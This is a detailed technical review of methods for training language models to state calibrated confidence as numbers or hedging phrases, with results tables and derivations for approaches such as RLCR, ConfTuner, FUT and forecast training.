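The table compares the resulting model with the same model before reinforcement learning and with a version trained only for correctness. The third row adds a second model of the same size, which reads the finished answer and estimates the chance that it is right. Calibration errors are in points, and the last three columns are averages over six sets of questions unlike those used in training.

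| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward plus second model | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

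The model trained for correctness was right 63% of the time, with a calibration error of 37 points and an AUROC of 0.50. Its calibration error and AUROC would have been the same if it had given 100% confidence for every answer. Training with RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model's calibration error was still large, at 21 points, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as on HotpotQA.

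The gains vary with the task and the starting model. When the researchers trained on mathematics problems instead, the calibration error was 10 points with RLCR and 26 with the correctness reward. When they started from the newer Qwen3-8B, the error on HotpotQA was still 23 points with RLCR, compared with 36 with the correctness reward.

The reward reduced calibration error more than the written analysis did. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its error on HotpotQA rose from 3 points to 9. Asking the correctness-trained model to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 37 to 34.

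The Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.37 with the correctness reward and 0.21 with RLCR. A model that gave 62% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.24, so most of the improvement could have come from replacing one constant with a better one, without adding new levels of confidence.

In one comparison run, Damani and colleagues took the finished correctness-trained model and used the Brier score to train only its analysis and confidence, not its answers. The calibration error fell from 37 points to 8, so the model's confidence roughly matched how often it was right overall. But the AUROC reached only 0.53, which means its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

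A model that gives only its best answer also rarely needs low probabilities. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR to responses with several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. In one example, the model reads a patient's symptoms and lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. This format makes the lower half of the scale useful, because a second or third guess should usually have a low probability.

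### Training the confidence alone

A simpler way to stop a model from giving wrong answers on purpose is to keep the answer fixed when scoring the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) does this with the log score. The model answers a trivia question, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and only this number affects the training.

The scale limits the model to 11 levels, and under the log score the outermost levels are the best choice only for narrow ranges of probability. A wrong answer at a confidence of 10 would receive an infinite penalty, so the method treats 10 as 99.9%, which makes the penalty 6.9. The penalty for a wrong answer at 9 is 2.3. Saying 10 therefore gives a better expected score than saying 9 only if the answer has at least about a 98% chance of being right, compared with 95% under the Brier score.

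For Llama-3-8B, the calibration error on trivia questions fell from 35 points to 2, and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Comparing ten separately reasoned answers takes far more computation and gave a lower AUROC of 0.82. Before training, most ratings were 8 or higher, and afterwards they covered a wider range.

The results on other subjects were weaker. On medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 45 points to 11 and the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On common-sense questions, calibration did not improve, but the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

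Reinforcement learning only scores the numbers that the model happens to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid this by using the probabilities the model calculates before it writes a number. If the scale has levels 0 to N and the model gives level i a probability of wᵢ, the loss for one answer is

Σ wᵢ (y − i/N)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it wrote its confidence many times. If the answer's true chance of being right is q, level i contributes an expected loss of q(1 − q) + (i/N − q)². The sum is a weighted average of these losses, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the level nearest to q. On a percentage scale, an answer with a two-thirds chance of being right should get 67%.

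Every example therefore adjusts every level, so the method takes little data and computing time. ConfTuner needed 2,000 questions with one response each, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. Each run of Rewarding Doubt took seven days on one processor of the same type. But the adjustment to each level is proportional to the probability the model already gives it, so a number that the model almost never writes becomes more likely only slowly. A model that habitually writes multiples of five could easily keep doing so after this kind of training.

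ConfTuner reduced Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error on HotpotQA from 48 points to 4. Across five question sets, the model's average error fell from 28 points to 11 and its average AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67, but its accuracy fell slightly on all five. Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, and its error on HotpotQA was still 42 points after training.

When Li and colleagues trained Llama on a 0–9 scale instead of percentages, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 6 points instead of 4, and its AUROC was 0.72 instead of 0.74. The difference is about as small as expected, because rounding to ten evenly spaced levels adds only about 0.001 to the Brier score.

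They also asked models trained on numbers to rate their confidence as high, medium or low. Llama's average AUROC was 0.65 with these ratings and 0.67 with percentages. The other two models scored 0.63 and 0.66 with the ratings, and 0.69 and 0.68 with percentages. Three levels therefore preserved most of the information in these models' percentages about which answers were right.

### Forecasts of news events

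Forecasting is a harder test because even a perfect forecaster can't be sure of most outcomes. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026. For each question, the model read summaries of news published before a cutoff date and wrote eight forecasts. The researchers scored the forecasts against what happened and updated the model with a version of GRPO.

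They repeated the training with five proper scoring rules, changing nothing else. Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two rules give extra weight to errors at low probabilities or near 50%. The table shows the results on 965 new questions.

| Scoring rule used as reward | Brier score | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
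|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 11.0 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 4.3 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 5.4 | 0.735 |
| Extra weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 4.5 | 0.737 |
| Extra weight near 50% | 0.173 | 9.5 | 0.737 |

Every rule improved the forecasts. The best trained models more than doubled the original model's small advantage over forecasting the average rate for every event. The rule that concentrates on the middle of the scale did worst, perhaps because most of the events did not happen and that rule hardly distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 15%.

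The differences between the log and Brier rewards are less reliable. When the researchers trained three models with each reward, the average Brier score was 0.165 for the log reward and 0.166 for the Brier reward, and the average AUROC was the same. The log-trained models were better calibrated on average (4.3 points against 6.6), but the runs overlapped.

All five trained models gave many more low probabilities than the original model, which makes sense because only 28.5% of the test events happened. Turtel and colleagues divided the improvement into less bias, better information and less noise, and found that less bias accounted for about 60% of it with both the log and Brier rewards. A forecaster could remove much of that bias by lowering every probability, without distinguishing any more levels than before.

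The standard version of GRPO would have damaged these forecasts. It divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and Turtel and colleagues left this step out, as did Damani and colleagues. The reason becomes clear if all eight forecasts for an event are close to p. Under the Brier score, an event that happens pushes them up with a force proportional to 1 − p, and one that does not happen pushes them down with a force proportional to p. Over many events with a true chance of q, the pushes balance when

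q(1 − p) = (1 − q)p,

which means that p equals q. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both pushes equally strong, so the forecasts drift towards 100% if q is above one half and towards 0% if it is below. A proper scoring rule then has the same effect as the plain distance, and the model learns two levels.

### Why small distinctions take so many outcomes

Even with the right reward, a model should learn large distinctions long before small ones. Suppose events of a certain kind have a true probability q of 73%, and the model assigns them a probability p. Correcting p to q improves the expected Brier score by (q − p)². This improvement is 0.053 if p is 50%, but only 0.0009 if p is 70%.

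The model never observes this expected gain, only individual outcomes. For an outcome y, the correction improves the score by

(y − p)² − (y − q)² = (q − p)(2y − p − q).

Only y is random here, and its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). The improvement therefore has a standard deviation of 2|q − p|√(q(1 − q)), and the sampling error of its average over n outcomes is that figure divided by √n. The average gain is as large as its sampling error when

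n = 4q(1 − q)/(q − p)².

| Current forecast (true chance 73%) | Gain in Brier score per question | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0529 | 15 |
| 60% | 0.0169 | 47 |
| 70% | 0.0009 | 876 |
| 72% | 0.0001 | 7,884 |

Each time the remaining error is halved, detecting the next correction takes four times as much data. These figures are also lenient, because they only require the gain to equal its sampling error, and a gain that small could easily be luck. Requiring a gain of twice the sampling error would multiply every figure by four. Using the log score doesn't help, because it gives the same formula for small corrections.

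Small differences in probability take fewer outcomes to detect near the ends of the scale, because outcomes there vary less. If the true chance is 3% and the model says 6%, it takes about 130 outcomes to detect the error, compared with 876 for a 3-point error when the true chance is 73%.

This calculation simplifies real training by assuming that the model treats all the events in question alike. What the model learns from one kind of event can also improve its forecasts of others. Still, the calculated numbers are large compared with the available data. If the forecasts for 7,076 training questions were spread evenly over 20 bands of 5 points, each band would contain about 350 outcomes. Writing eight forecasts per question doesn't add outcomes, because all eight share the same one.

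Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, tested the effect of this noise by training a small model in three ways on arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. The first scored the model by its distance from the right answer. The second treated the right answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100 rather than 0, and scored the model against the number drawn. The third rewarded only the correct format. After 512 problems, the model trained the first way gave the exact answer 75% of the time, and the one trained the third way about 67%. The models trained on random draws averaged 65%, so they had learned nothing measurable from them.

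Levy's models came to answer 50% to every question in a separate attempt to train on the outcomes of real events. This is the most extreme collapse in any of these studies, but it is weak evidence about proper scoring rules in general. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that the runs had used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and that this weakened the outcome-based results. The larger model that Turtel and colleagues trained without that step did learn from single outcomes.

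### Targets between 0 and 1

If training could use the true probability as its target, a single question would be enough to show that 70% should have been 73%. True probabilities are almost never available, but market prices are one substitute. Levy trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on the prices of the 512 most heavily traded questions on the prediction market Polymarket. It then matched the market's prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, with an average log score of 0.42 compared with 0.62. A model trained this way also learns the market's mistakes.

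Quiz questions have no market price, but a model's own samples can provide a target. Jenane, Walha and colleagues used this approach with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (March 2026).

1. The model answers each training question several times. A program converts the answers into vectors that represent their meaning and calculates an entropy, which is low when the answers agree and high when they differ.
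2. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to questions with known answers. The curve converts the entropy into a probability that the answer is wrong.
3. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to state this probability u after a single answer. If the target is t, the reward is 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|).

The plain distance is safe here because the target is a probability rather than an outcome of 0 or 1. However, the reward stops rising once the model is within 5 percentage points of the target, so it doesn't encourage greater precision. A model that used only the ten levels 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% could always earn the maximum reward.

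With the smoother target, the calibration error on trivia and general search questions was 7 points, compared with 16 for the same model trained with a Brier reward and 42 before training. On school mathematics problems, which neither version had trained on, the error was 3 points with the smoother target and 33 with the Brier reward. The Brier reward was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the trivia and search questions, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.82, and the two were equal on the mathematics problems.

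When a model repeats the same mistake across samples, sample agreement still counts the repetition as confidence. The curve in the second step corrects for this only on average, because it gives the same target to every question with the same entropy, whether the model's consistent answer is right or wrong.

### How many levels the trained models use

None of these papers seems to count the distinct values a model uses after training, which is the most direct measure of granularity. They describe the spread in other ways.

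| Method | Values the scale allows | Reported spread after training |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Any number from 0 to 1 | Covers the whole range, with many ratings between 40% and 80% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 11 | Wider than before training, with more low ratings |
| ConfTuner | 101 for Llama, 10 for the other models | Accuracy within each band of confidence |
| Agreement between samples | Any number from 0 to 1 | Rank correlation of 0.67 with the targets |
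| Forecast training | Any number from 0.001 to 0.999 | Many more low probabilities than before |

The best evidence of finer levels comes from RLCR. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues divided the model's confidence ratings into ten bands and found that accuracy rose with stated confidence and stayed close to it. A substantial share of the answers fell in the middle bands, so the model probably distinguished more than three levels on the kind of question it had trained on. The model trained for correctness rated its confidence above 90% on almost all answers.

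Overall scores can't show whether a model uses more than three levels of confidence, because three levels are enough to earn most of the available reward. RLCR's Brier score of 0.21 is about 0.025 better than the score from a constant rating of 62%, which implies that the chance of being right varied between its ratings with a standard deviation of roughly 16 points. Three well-placed levels would preserve between 80% and 90% of that advantage, depending on whether the chances follow a bell curve or are spread evenly. A model that stopped at three levels would therefore lose only about 0.003 to 0.005 in expected reward.

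Researchers could easily count the distinct values in such studies, but checking that neighbouring values differ in accuracy takes a lot of data. With 1,000 answers rated 70% and another 1,000 rated 75%, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 2 points, so even a 5-point difference would be only about 2.5 standard errors from zero.

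## Training models to choose graded words

A model that has learned to state 70% confidence accurately still needs a word for it when the user wants an ordinary sentence. No answer key lists the right word, so researchers have based their standards on tables of what phrases mean to people, the forecasts readers make after reading an answer, and numbers the model had already learned to state.

### Five labels for arithmetic

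Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to give a confidence label after each answer to an arithmetic problem. They sorted the problems into types and measured how often GPT-3 got each type right. They labeled each problem with the accuracy for its type, written either as a percentage or as one of five words, from "lowest" to "highest", each covering 20 percentage points. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 problems, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and the label.

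A confidence label assigned to a whole type of problem can be wrong for a single problem of that type. For example, the answer to 10 × 10 might get a low confidence label because GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplications.

After training on addition and subtraction, the model rated its confidence in its answers to questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. When it used percentages, its Brier score was 0.220. Giving every answer the confidence that had worked best on the training problems scored a worse 0.341. But that constant was 31 points too low for the new questions, which added 0.311², or 0.097, to its Brier score. A constant at the right level would have scored about 0.244, so most of the model's advantage came from getting its average confidence roughly right. On multiplication and division, the model scored 0.155, no better than the constant's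 0.153.

The five words worked about as well as percentages, and meaningless names worked slightly better than the words. The model had evidently learned the five words as codes, without relying on their English meanings. It also seemed to give only percentages that were in its training labels, so the labels determined how many levels it could express.

### A phrase for every level of agreement

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which uses ordinary hedges and doesn't need correct answers to train on.

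1. The model answers a question ten times.
2. For each answer, a second model checks how many of the other nine do not contradict it. This share is the intrinsic confidence in the answer.
3. A table converts the share into a phrase. The researchers based it on a meta-analysis of what people take such phrases to mean.
4. Another language model works the phrase into the answer, or a template adds it at the end, as in "It is likely."
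5. The researchers fine-tune the model on all ten hedged answers, including the improbable ones.

Training on all ten answers is meant to change the model's wording without changing its beliefs. If seven of the ten name Woody Allen as a film's director, seven of the ten training examples still name him. The method also takes little compute. Preparing the data from 5,654 PopQA questions took 15 hours, and training took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

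On PopQA, three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.71 to 0.79 for faithfulness with the phrase inside the sentence, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 when prompted to hedge. Adding the phrase at the end worked less well. The largest model, OLMo2 13B, lost at most 3.6 percentage points of accuracy compared with an ordinary prompt.

A model that expressed 50% confidence in every claim would score 0.75, so these scores alone don't show that the phrases distinguish finely between levels of confidence. The spread of phrases is more informative. The table shows how often OLMo2 13B used each phrase on 932 PopQA questions, and how often a version trained to output a number gave one in the same band.

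| Intrinsic confidence | Phrase | Share of answers with the phrase | Share with a number in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | impossible | 34% | 1% |
| 10–20% | almost impossible | 20% | 18% |
| 20–30% | unlikely | 3% | 23% |
| 30–40% | somewhat doubtful | 16% | 22% |
| 40–55% | possible | 7% | 24% |
| 55–70% | likely | 6% | 11% |
| 70–80% | quite likely | 3% | 1% |
| 80–90% | very likely | 8% | 0% |
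| 90–100% | certain | 2% | 0% |

The model used all nine phrases, with an entropy equal to that of about six equally common ones, so its vocabulary was wider than "no", "maybe" and "yes". But the versions with words and numbers expressed very different levels of confidence, even though they started from the same model and learned from the same confidence estimates. The version with words put 54% of its answers at 20% or below, while the version with numbers put only 19% there and never went above 80%. Their faithfulness scores were nearly equal, at 0.78 and 0.81, so individual levels can be quite wrong even when the score is near 0.8.

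The lowest phrases also produce strange answers. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. This is accurate if the model's best guess has a 25% chance of being right, but the user asked for a name and got something close to a denial. A person would more naturally say "my best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm probably wrong". The table works better for claims made by someone else than for the model's own guesses.

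Having only nine levels adds little error by itself, since rounding evenly spread beliefs to nine equal bands raises the Brier score by only 0.001. The exact choice of phrases also matters little. Faithfulness was 0.80 with a second set of phrases, which ran from "highly improbable" to "definite", and also when the training data alternated between the two sets.

### Rewarding the reader's forecast

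A table of phrases works only if readers understand the phrases as the table assumes. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this assumption by rewarding a model for how its text affects a reader's forecasts. The paper defines a model as calibrated for a particular reader if that reader makes calibrated forecasts about related questions after reading the model's text.

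Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same subject, and another model merged them into one summary that gave a confidence level for each claim. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the summary included both names with matching degrees of confidence, sometimes in numbers and sometimes in words. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on these summaries, which gave it an initial ability to express confidence.

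The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote a paragraph on the subject of a question with a known answer, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

Suppose that a patient has condition A with a probability of 60% and condition B otherwise. A confident report of A leads the reader to put 95% on A and 5% on B, and the average reward is

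0.6 ln 0.95 + 0.4 ln 0.05 = −1.23.

A report that leads the reader to assign 60% to A and 40% to B earns −0.67 on average. The hedged report therefore scores higher, although both reports name A as the more likely condition. The reward is also higher when the report mentions B, which a single hedge on A would leave out.

The trained model was significantly better calibrated than models the researchers had fine-tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. This held in evaluations by both people and language models. Band and colleagues also found improvements on scientific and biomedical questions and on biographies, a task the model had not trained on.

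### What a vague word costs

Rewarding the reader's forecast has a consequence for words in particular, because different readers give the same word different probabilities. Suppose that the true chance is p and that readers take a word to mean R, which averages r and has variance v. Compared with a reader who knows p exactly, the expected addition to the Brier score is

E[(R − p)²] = (r − p)² + v.

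The first term is the error from choosing a word whose average meaning is off, which better training can remove. The second is the error from disagreement among readers, which remains even if the word's average meaning is exactly right.

If readings have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, v is 0.01. That is slightly more than the average loss from rounding evenly spread beliefs to three well-placed levels (0.009), and five times the loss from rounding them to seven (0.002). A model that expresses exact probabilities in words whose readings vary this much therefore does no better, on average, than one that reports one of three numbers.

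Adding words helps if the new ones are as clear as the old. Moving from three to seven levels lowers the mean squared error by about 0.008. But the words in between are often less familiar, and the gain would disappear if they raised the typical spread in the numbers readers assign to a word from 10 points to about 13. If two readers see neighbouring words from a set of seven evenly spaced ones, and the spread is 10 points, the reader with the higher word will give the lower number about 16% of the time. With three words, the figure is about 1%.

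Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, give a version of the formula for single outcomes, and their data suggest how large the spread can be. As a substitute for human readers, they had three language models each give three ratings of how confident an answer sounds. Their figures imply a standard deviation of about 8 points in a group of answers with an average rating of 81%, and about 19 points in a group with an average of 45%, although they had selected both groups for relatively close agreement. A spread of 19 points adds a penalty of about 0.035. Words seem to be vaguest in the middle of the scale, where speakers most need something more precise than "maybe".

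People interpret a number in almost the same way, so a reward based on human readers' forecasts should push a model towards statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". This effect may be weaker with a simulated reader, which probably interprets a word more consistently than a varied group of people would.

### Numbers first, words afterwards

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, separated the two problems by training models to state a faithful number after every sentence and then having another model turn the numbers into hedges. A developer can then change the style of the hedges without repeating the expensive training.

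During reinforcement learning, the model writes 32 responses to each question. If a sentence has a stated confidence of c and an intrinsic confidence of g, its faithfulness reward is

1 − (c − g)².

This has the form of a Brier score, with the model's own consistency in place of the outcome. Its average over the sentences has a weight of 12. Correctness and calibration against the right answer have a weight of 1 each, and two rewards for following the format have a weight of 3 each. Stating 90% where intrinsic confidence is 60% therefore lowers the reward by 12 × 0.3², or 1.08 points, slightly more than the 1 point for a correct answer.

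The unusual part is a second judgement. After each response, the model estimates from 0 to 1 how well its stated confidence matches its true confidence. The researchers compare this estimate, F, with the share of sentences, S, in which the two really were within 10 points of each other, and calculate

Z = 1 − (F − S)².

If a response is more faithful than its group's average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its training signal by 1 + Z. Suppose every sentence was within 10 points, so S is 1. A model that estimated S at 0.9 gets a multiplier of 1.99, and one that estimated 0.2 gets 1.36. Good self-assessment therefore strengthens the training signal from a faithful response, but it can't make an unfaithful one count as a success.

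The table gives average faithfulness over ten tasks, measured with a variant of the earlier score that covers only the range of intrinsic confidence a model shows. The researchers trained FUT themselves for comparison. "Prompt" means a *MetaFaith*-style prompt.

| Model | Original | Prompt | FUT | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With self-judgement | After rewriting in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
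| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With the same kind of prompt, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, so these small trained models were more faithful than much stronger ones. The trained models were still not very precise. A score of 0.83 means that stated and intrinsic confidence differed by about 17 points on average. Sorting claims correctly into three levels would score about 0.89, even after allowing for error in estimating intrinsic confidence from 20 samples.

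Liu and colleagues report that self-judgement improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure comes from Qwen3-8B, which ordinary training made slightly less faithful. For the other three models, the improvement was about 9%.

It is also unclear how much of this comes from self-judgement. The multiplier increases the weight of every response with above-average faithfulness, usually by a large factor. A fixed multiplier might have much the same effect, but none of the published comparisons seems to test one. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Replacing the squared difference in Z with the plain difference reduced Llama's score from 0.84 to 0.77, the same as ordinary training, and tightening the 10-point margin to 5 points reduced it to 0.74.

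### Putting the numbers into words

Liu and colleagues built their table of hedges from surveys, including the University of Illinois one, in which people rated how confident various phrases sound. They sorted the phrases by average rating into bands of 5 percentage points. For each sentence, the rewriting model receives up to 20 phrases from the right band and a description of the user's preferred style. Using several phrases per band addresses a weakness of FUT, whose table has only one per band.

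Rewriting hardly changed the faithfulness scores, and bands of 10 points worked about as well as bands of 5. The formula for reader variance would predict this, because the gain from halving such narrow bands is far smaller than the loss from disagreement among readers. However, a single language model judged how confident the rewritten sentences sounded, so the scores don't include the loss from disagreement among human readers.

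The published examples show the difference in style. When asked who produced the film *Compliance*, the FUT-trained Llama once replied, "It is quite likely that the producer of 'Compliance' is unknown to me," attaching a stock phrase to a sentence that didn't need one. The rewritten answers named a producer and added remarks such as "I wouldn't stake much on that".

Three graduate students who work with language models compared the two methods on 120 examples. For each example, they saw three responses from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Counting a tie as half a win, they preferred the rewritten responses 98% of the time for diversity and naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for suitability to the context.

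Such one-sided results are good evidence that the rewritten hedges read better. But the students didn't estimate how likely each answer was to be right, so we can't tell from the study whether varied hedges convey confidence more accurately than repeated ones. Variety could even make confidence harder to convey, because readers can gradually learn how often answers marked "very likely" are right, but have to interpret each new phrase from scratch.

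### Faithful confidence in wrong answers

A hedge can accurately reflect a model's confidence and still mislead. FUT measures confidence by agreement between samples, so it trains a model to call a wrong answer "certain" when the samples repeat it. Its developers accept this because they leave the correctness of the model's beliefs to other stages of training.

The problem can be serious. Besides faithfulness, Liu and colleagues calculated the Brier score of intrinsic confidence against correctness. After training with self-judgement, Llama-3.1-8B was right 41% of the time on average and had a Brier score of 0.26. Setting the confidence of every answer to the model's average accuracy on that task would have scored 0.24 or better. Qwen3-4B, with a score of 0.28, also did worse than this baseline, while the other two models did better.

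A listener who took Llama's or Qwen3-4B's confidence at face value would therefore have been better off knowing only the model's average accuracy on each task. For Llama, the self-judgement step raised faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84 compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but worsened this Brier score from 0.20 to 0.26. The small weight on correctness in the reward was not enough to prevent this.

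Methods that use known answers address this problem directly. Band and colleagues reward a model according to the probability that the reader gives to the right answer, so sounding sure of a repeated mistake does not raise the reward. The drawback is that these methods need questions with known answers, whereas FUT needs only questions.

### Correcting the confidence before choosing the phrase

Developers can also correct a model's hedges without retraining it. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang et al., 2025) represents each hedging word as a distribution of probabilities instead of a single number, and replaces badly calibrated words with others. For instance, if claims marked "likely" were right only half the time, such a method might replace "likely" with "possibly".

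Yeh and colleagues object that treating words one at a time ignores context and sentences with several hedges. Replacing words also can't distinguish two claims that the speaker described with the same word.

Their own method, Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration, can take its confidence from another source. The version that worked best proceeds as follows.

1. The model answers a question 20 times, and another model groups answers with the same meaning. The share in the largest group is the starting confidence.
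2. An S-shaped curve converts this share μ into σ(w · logit μ + b), where σ is the logistic function. The researchers fit w and b to questions with known answers, so that the result matches how often such answers are right.
3. A search finds the five closest phrases in a lexicon. Each entry is a distribution fitted to as many as 180 ratings by language models, and the search compares both the average and the spread.
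4. A language model rewrites the answer with the help of these phrases.

The table gives averages over five models. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension. Language models again acted as the readers, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings.

| Questions | Calibration error (points): original answers | Prompted to hedge | Rewritten | AUROC: original answers | Prompted to hedge | Rewritten |
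|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 21 | 18 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 32 | 31 | 13 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 37 | 35 | 20 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Calibration improved much more than discrimination because the curve raises or lowers confidence without reordering the answers, which can't improve the AUROC. The AUROC improved because Yeh and colleagues used agreement between samples as the source of confidence. When they took confidence from the model's original wording instead, the AUROC barely changed. Rewriting can only pass on distinctions that the source of confidence already contains.

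Matching the spread is a questionable choice. If two phrases have the right average meaning, the formula for reader variance favours the one that readers agree on more. The search in step 3 will instead choose the vaguer phrase if the estimate behind the answer is spread out. The vaguer phrase may help a listener who takes vagueness as a sign that the estimate is uncertain, but it makes the probability harder to recover.

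Faithfulness divergence, one of the measures that Yeh and colleagues use to judge success, also gives vaguer wording a better score in some cases. Despite its name, it compares wording with the right answer, not with the model's intrinsic confidence. For a wrong answer that sounds 75% sure on average, the penalty shrinks as readers disagree more about how sure it sounds, whereas the expected Brier score gets worse. Yeh and colleagues present the measure as a diagnostic tool, not as a training goal.

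### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

FUT worked well on tasks similar to the training task. OLMo2 13B trained on PopQA scored 0.78 on PopQA, and 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of short factual questions. When Liu and colleagues tested FUT on ten tasks that also included mathematics and science, its average was only 0.66 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.67 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to 38%.

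Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on examples with measured confidence, 200 from each of the ten test tasks, so none of those tasks was entirely new to the models. They nevertheless describe their method as generalising from a single dataset, because the reinforcement learning used only PopQA questions. For Llama, the supervised fine-tuning alone raised faithfulness from 0.60 to 0.72, half of the total improvement.

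The version without the supervised stage is a fairer test. Llama still averaged about 0.81, so most of its gain carried over from PopQA. Qwen3-8B averaged only about 0.69, compared with 0.83 for the full method. It scored just 0.65 on PopQA itself, so the change of task was not its only problem. The supervised stage also taught the models the required format, which they learned less well without it.

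Yeh and colleagues tested transfer by fitting the curve on one set of questions and using it on another. When confidence was measured by agreement between samples, calibration error fell by 30% to 62% in all six combinations. On MMLU, the curve fitted on TruthfulQA worked better than the one fitted on MMLU itself.

These results are weaker evidence of graded language than they seem. The models were overconfident on all three sets of questions, so a curve that lowered confidence on one set would usually help on the others. Yeh and colleagues attribute the surprising MMLU result to stronger overconfidence on TruthfulQA, which produced a curve with a larger correction. On a task where a model was underconfident, the same curve would make its wording even more underconfident.
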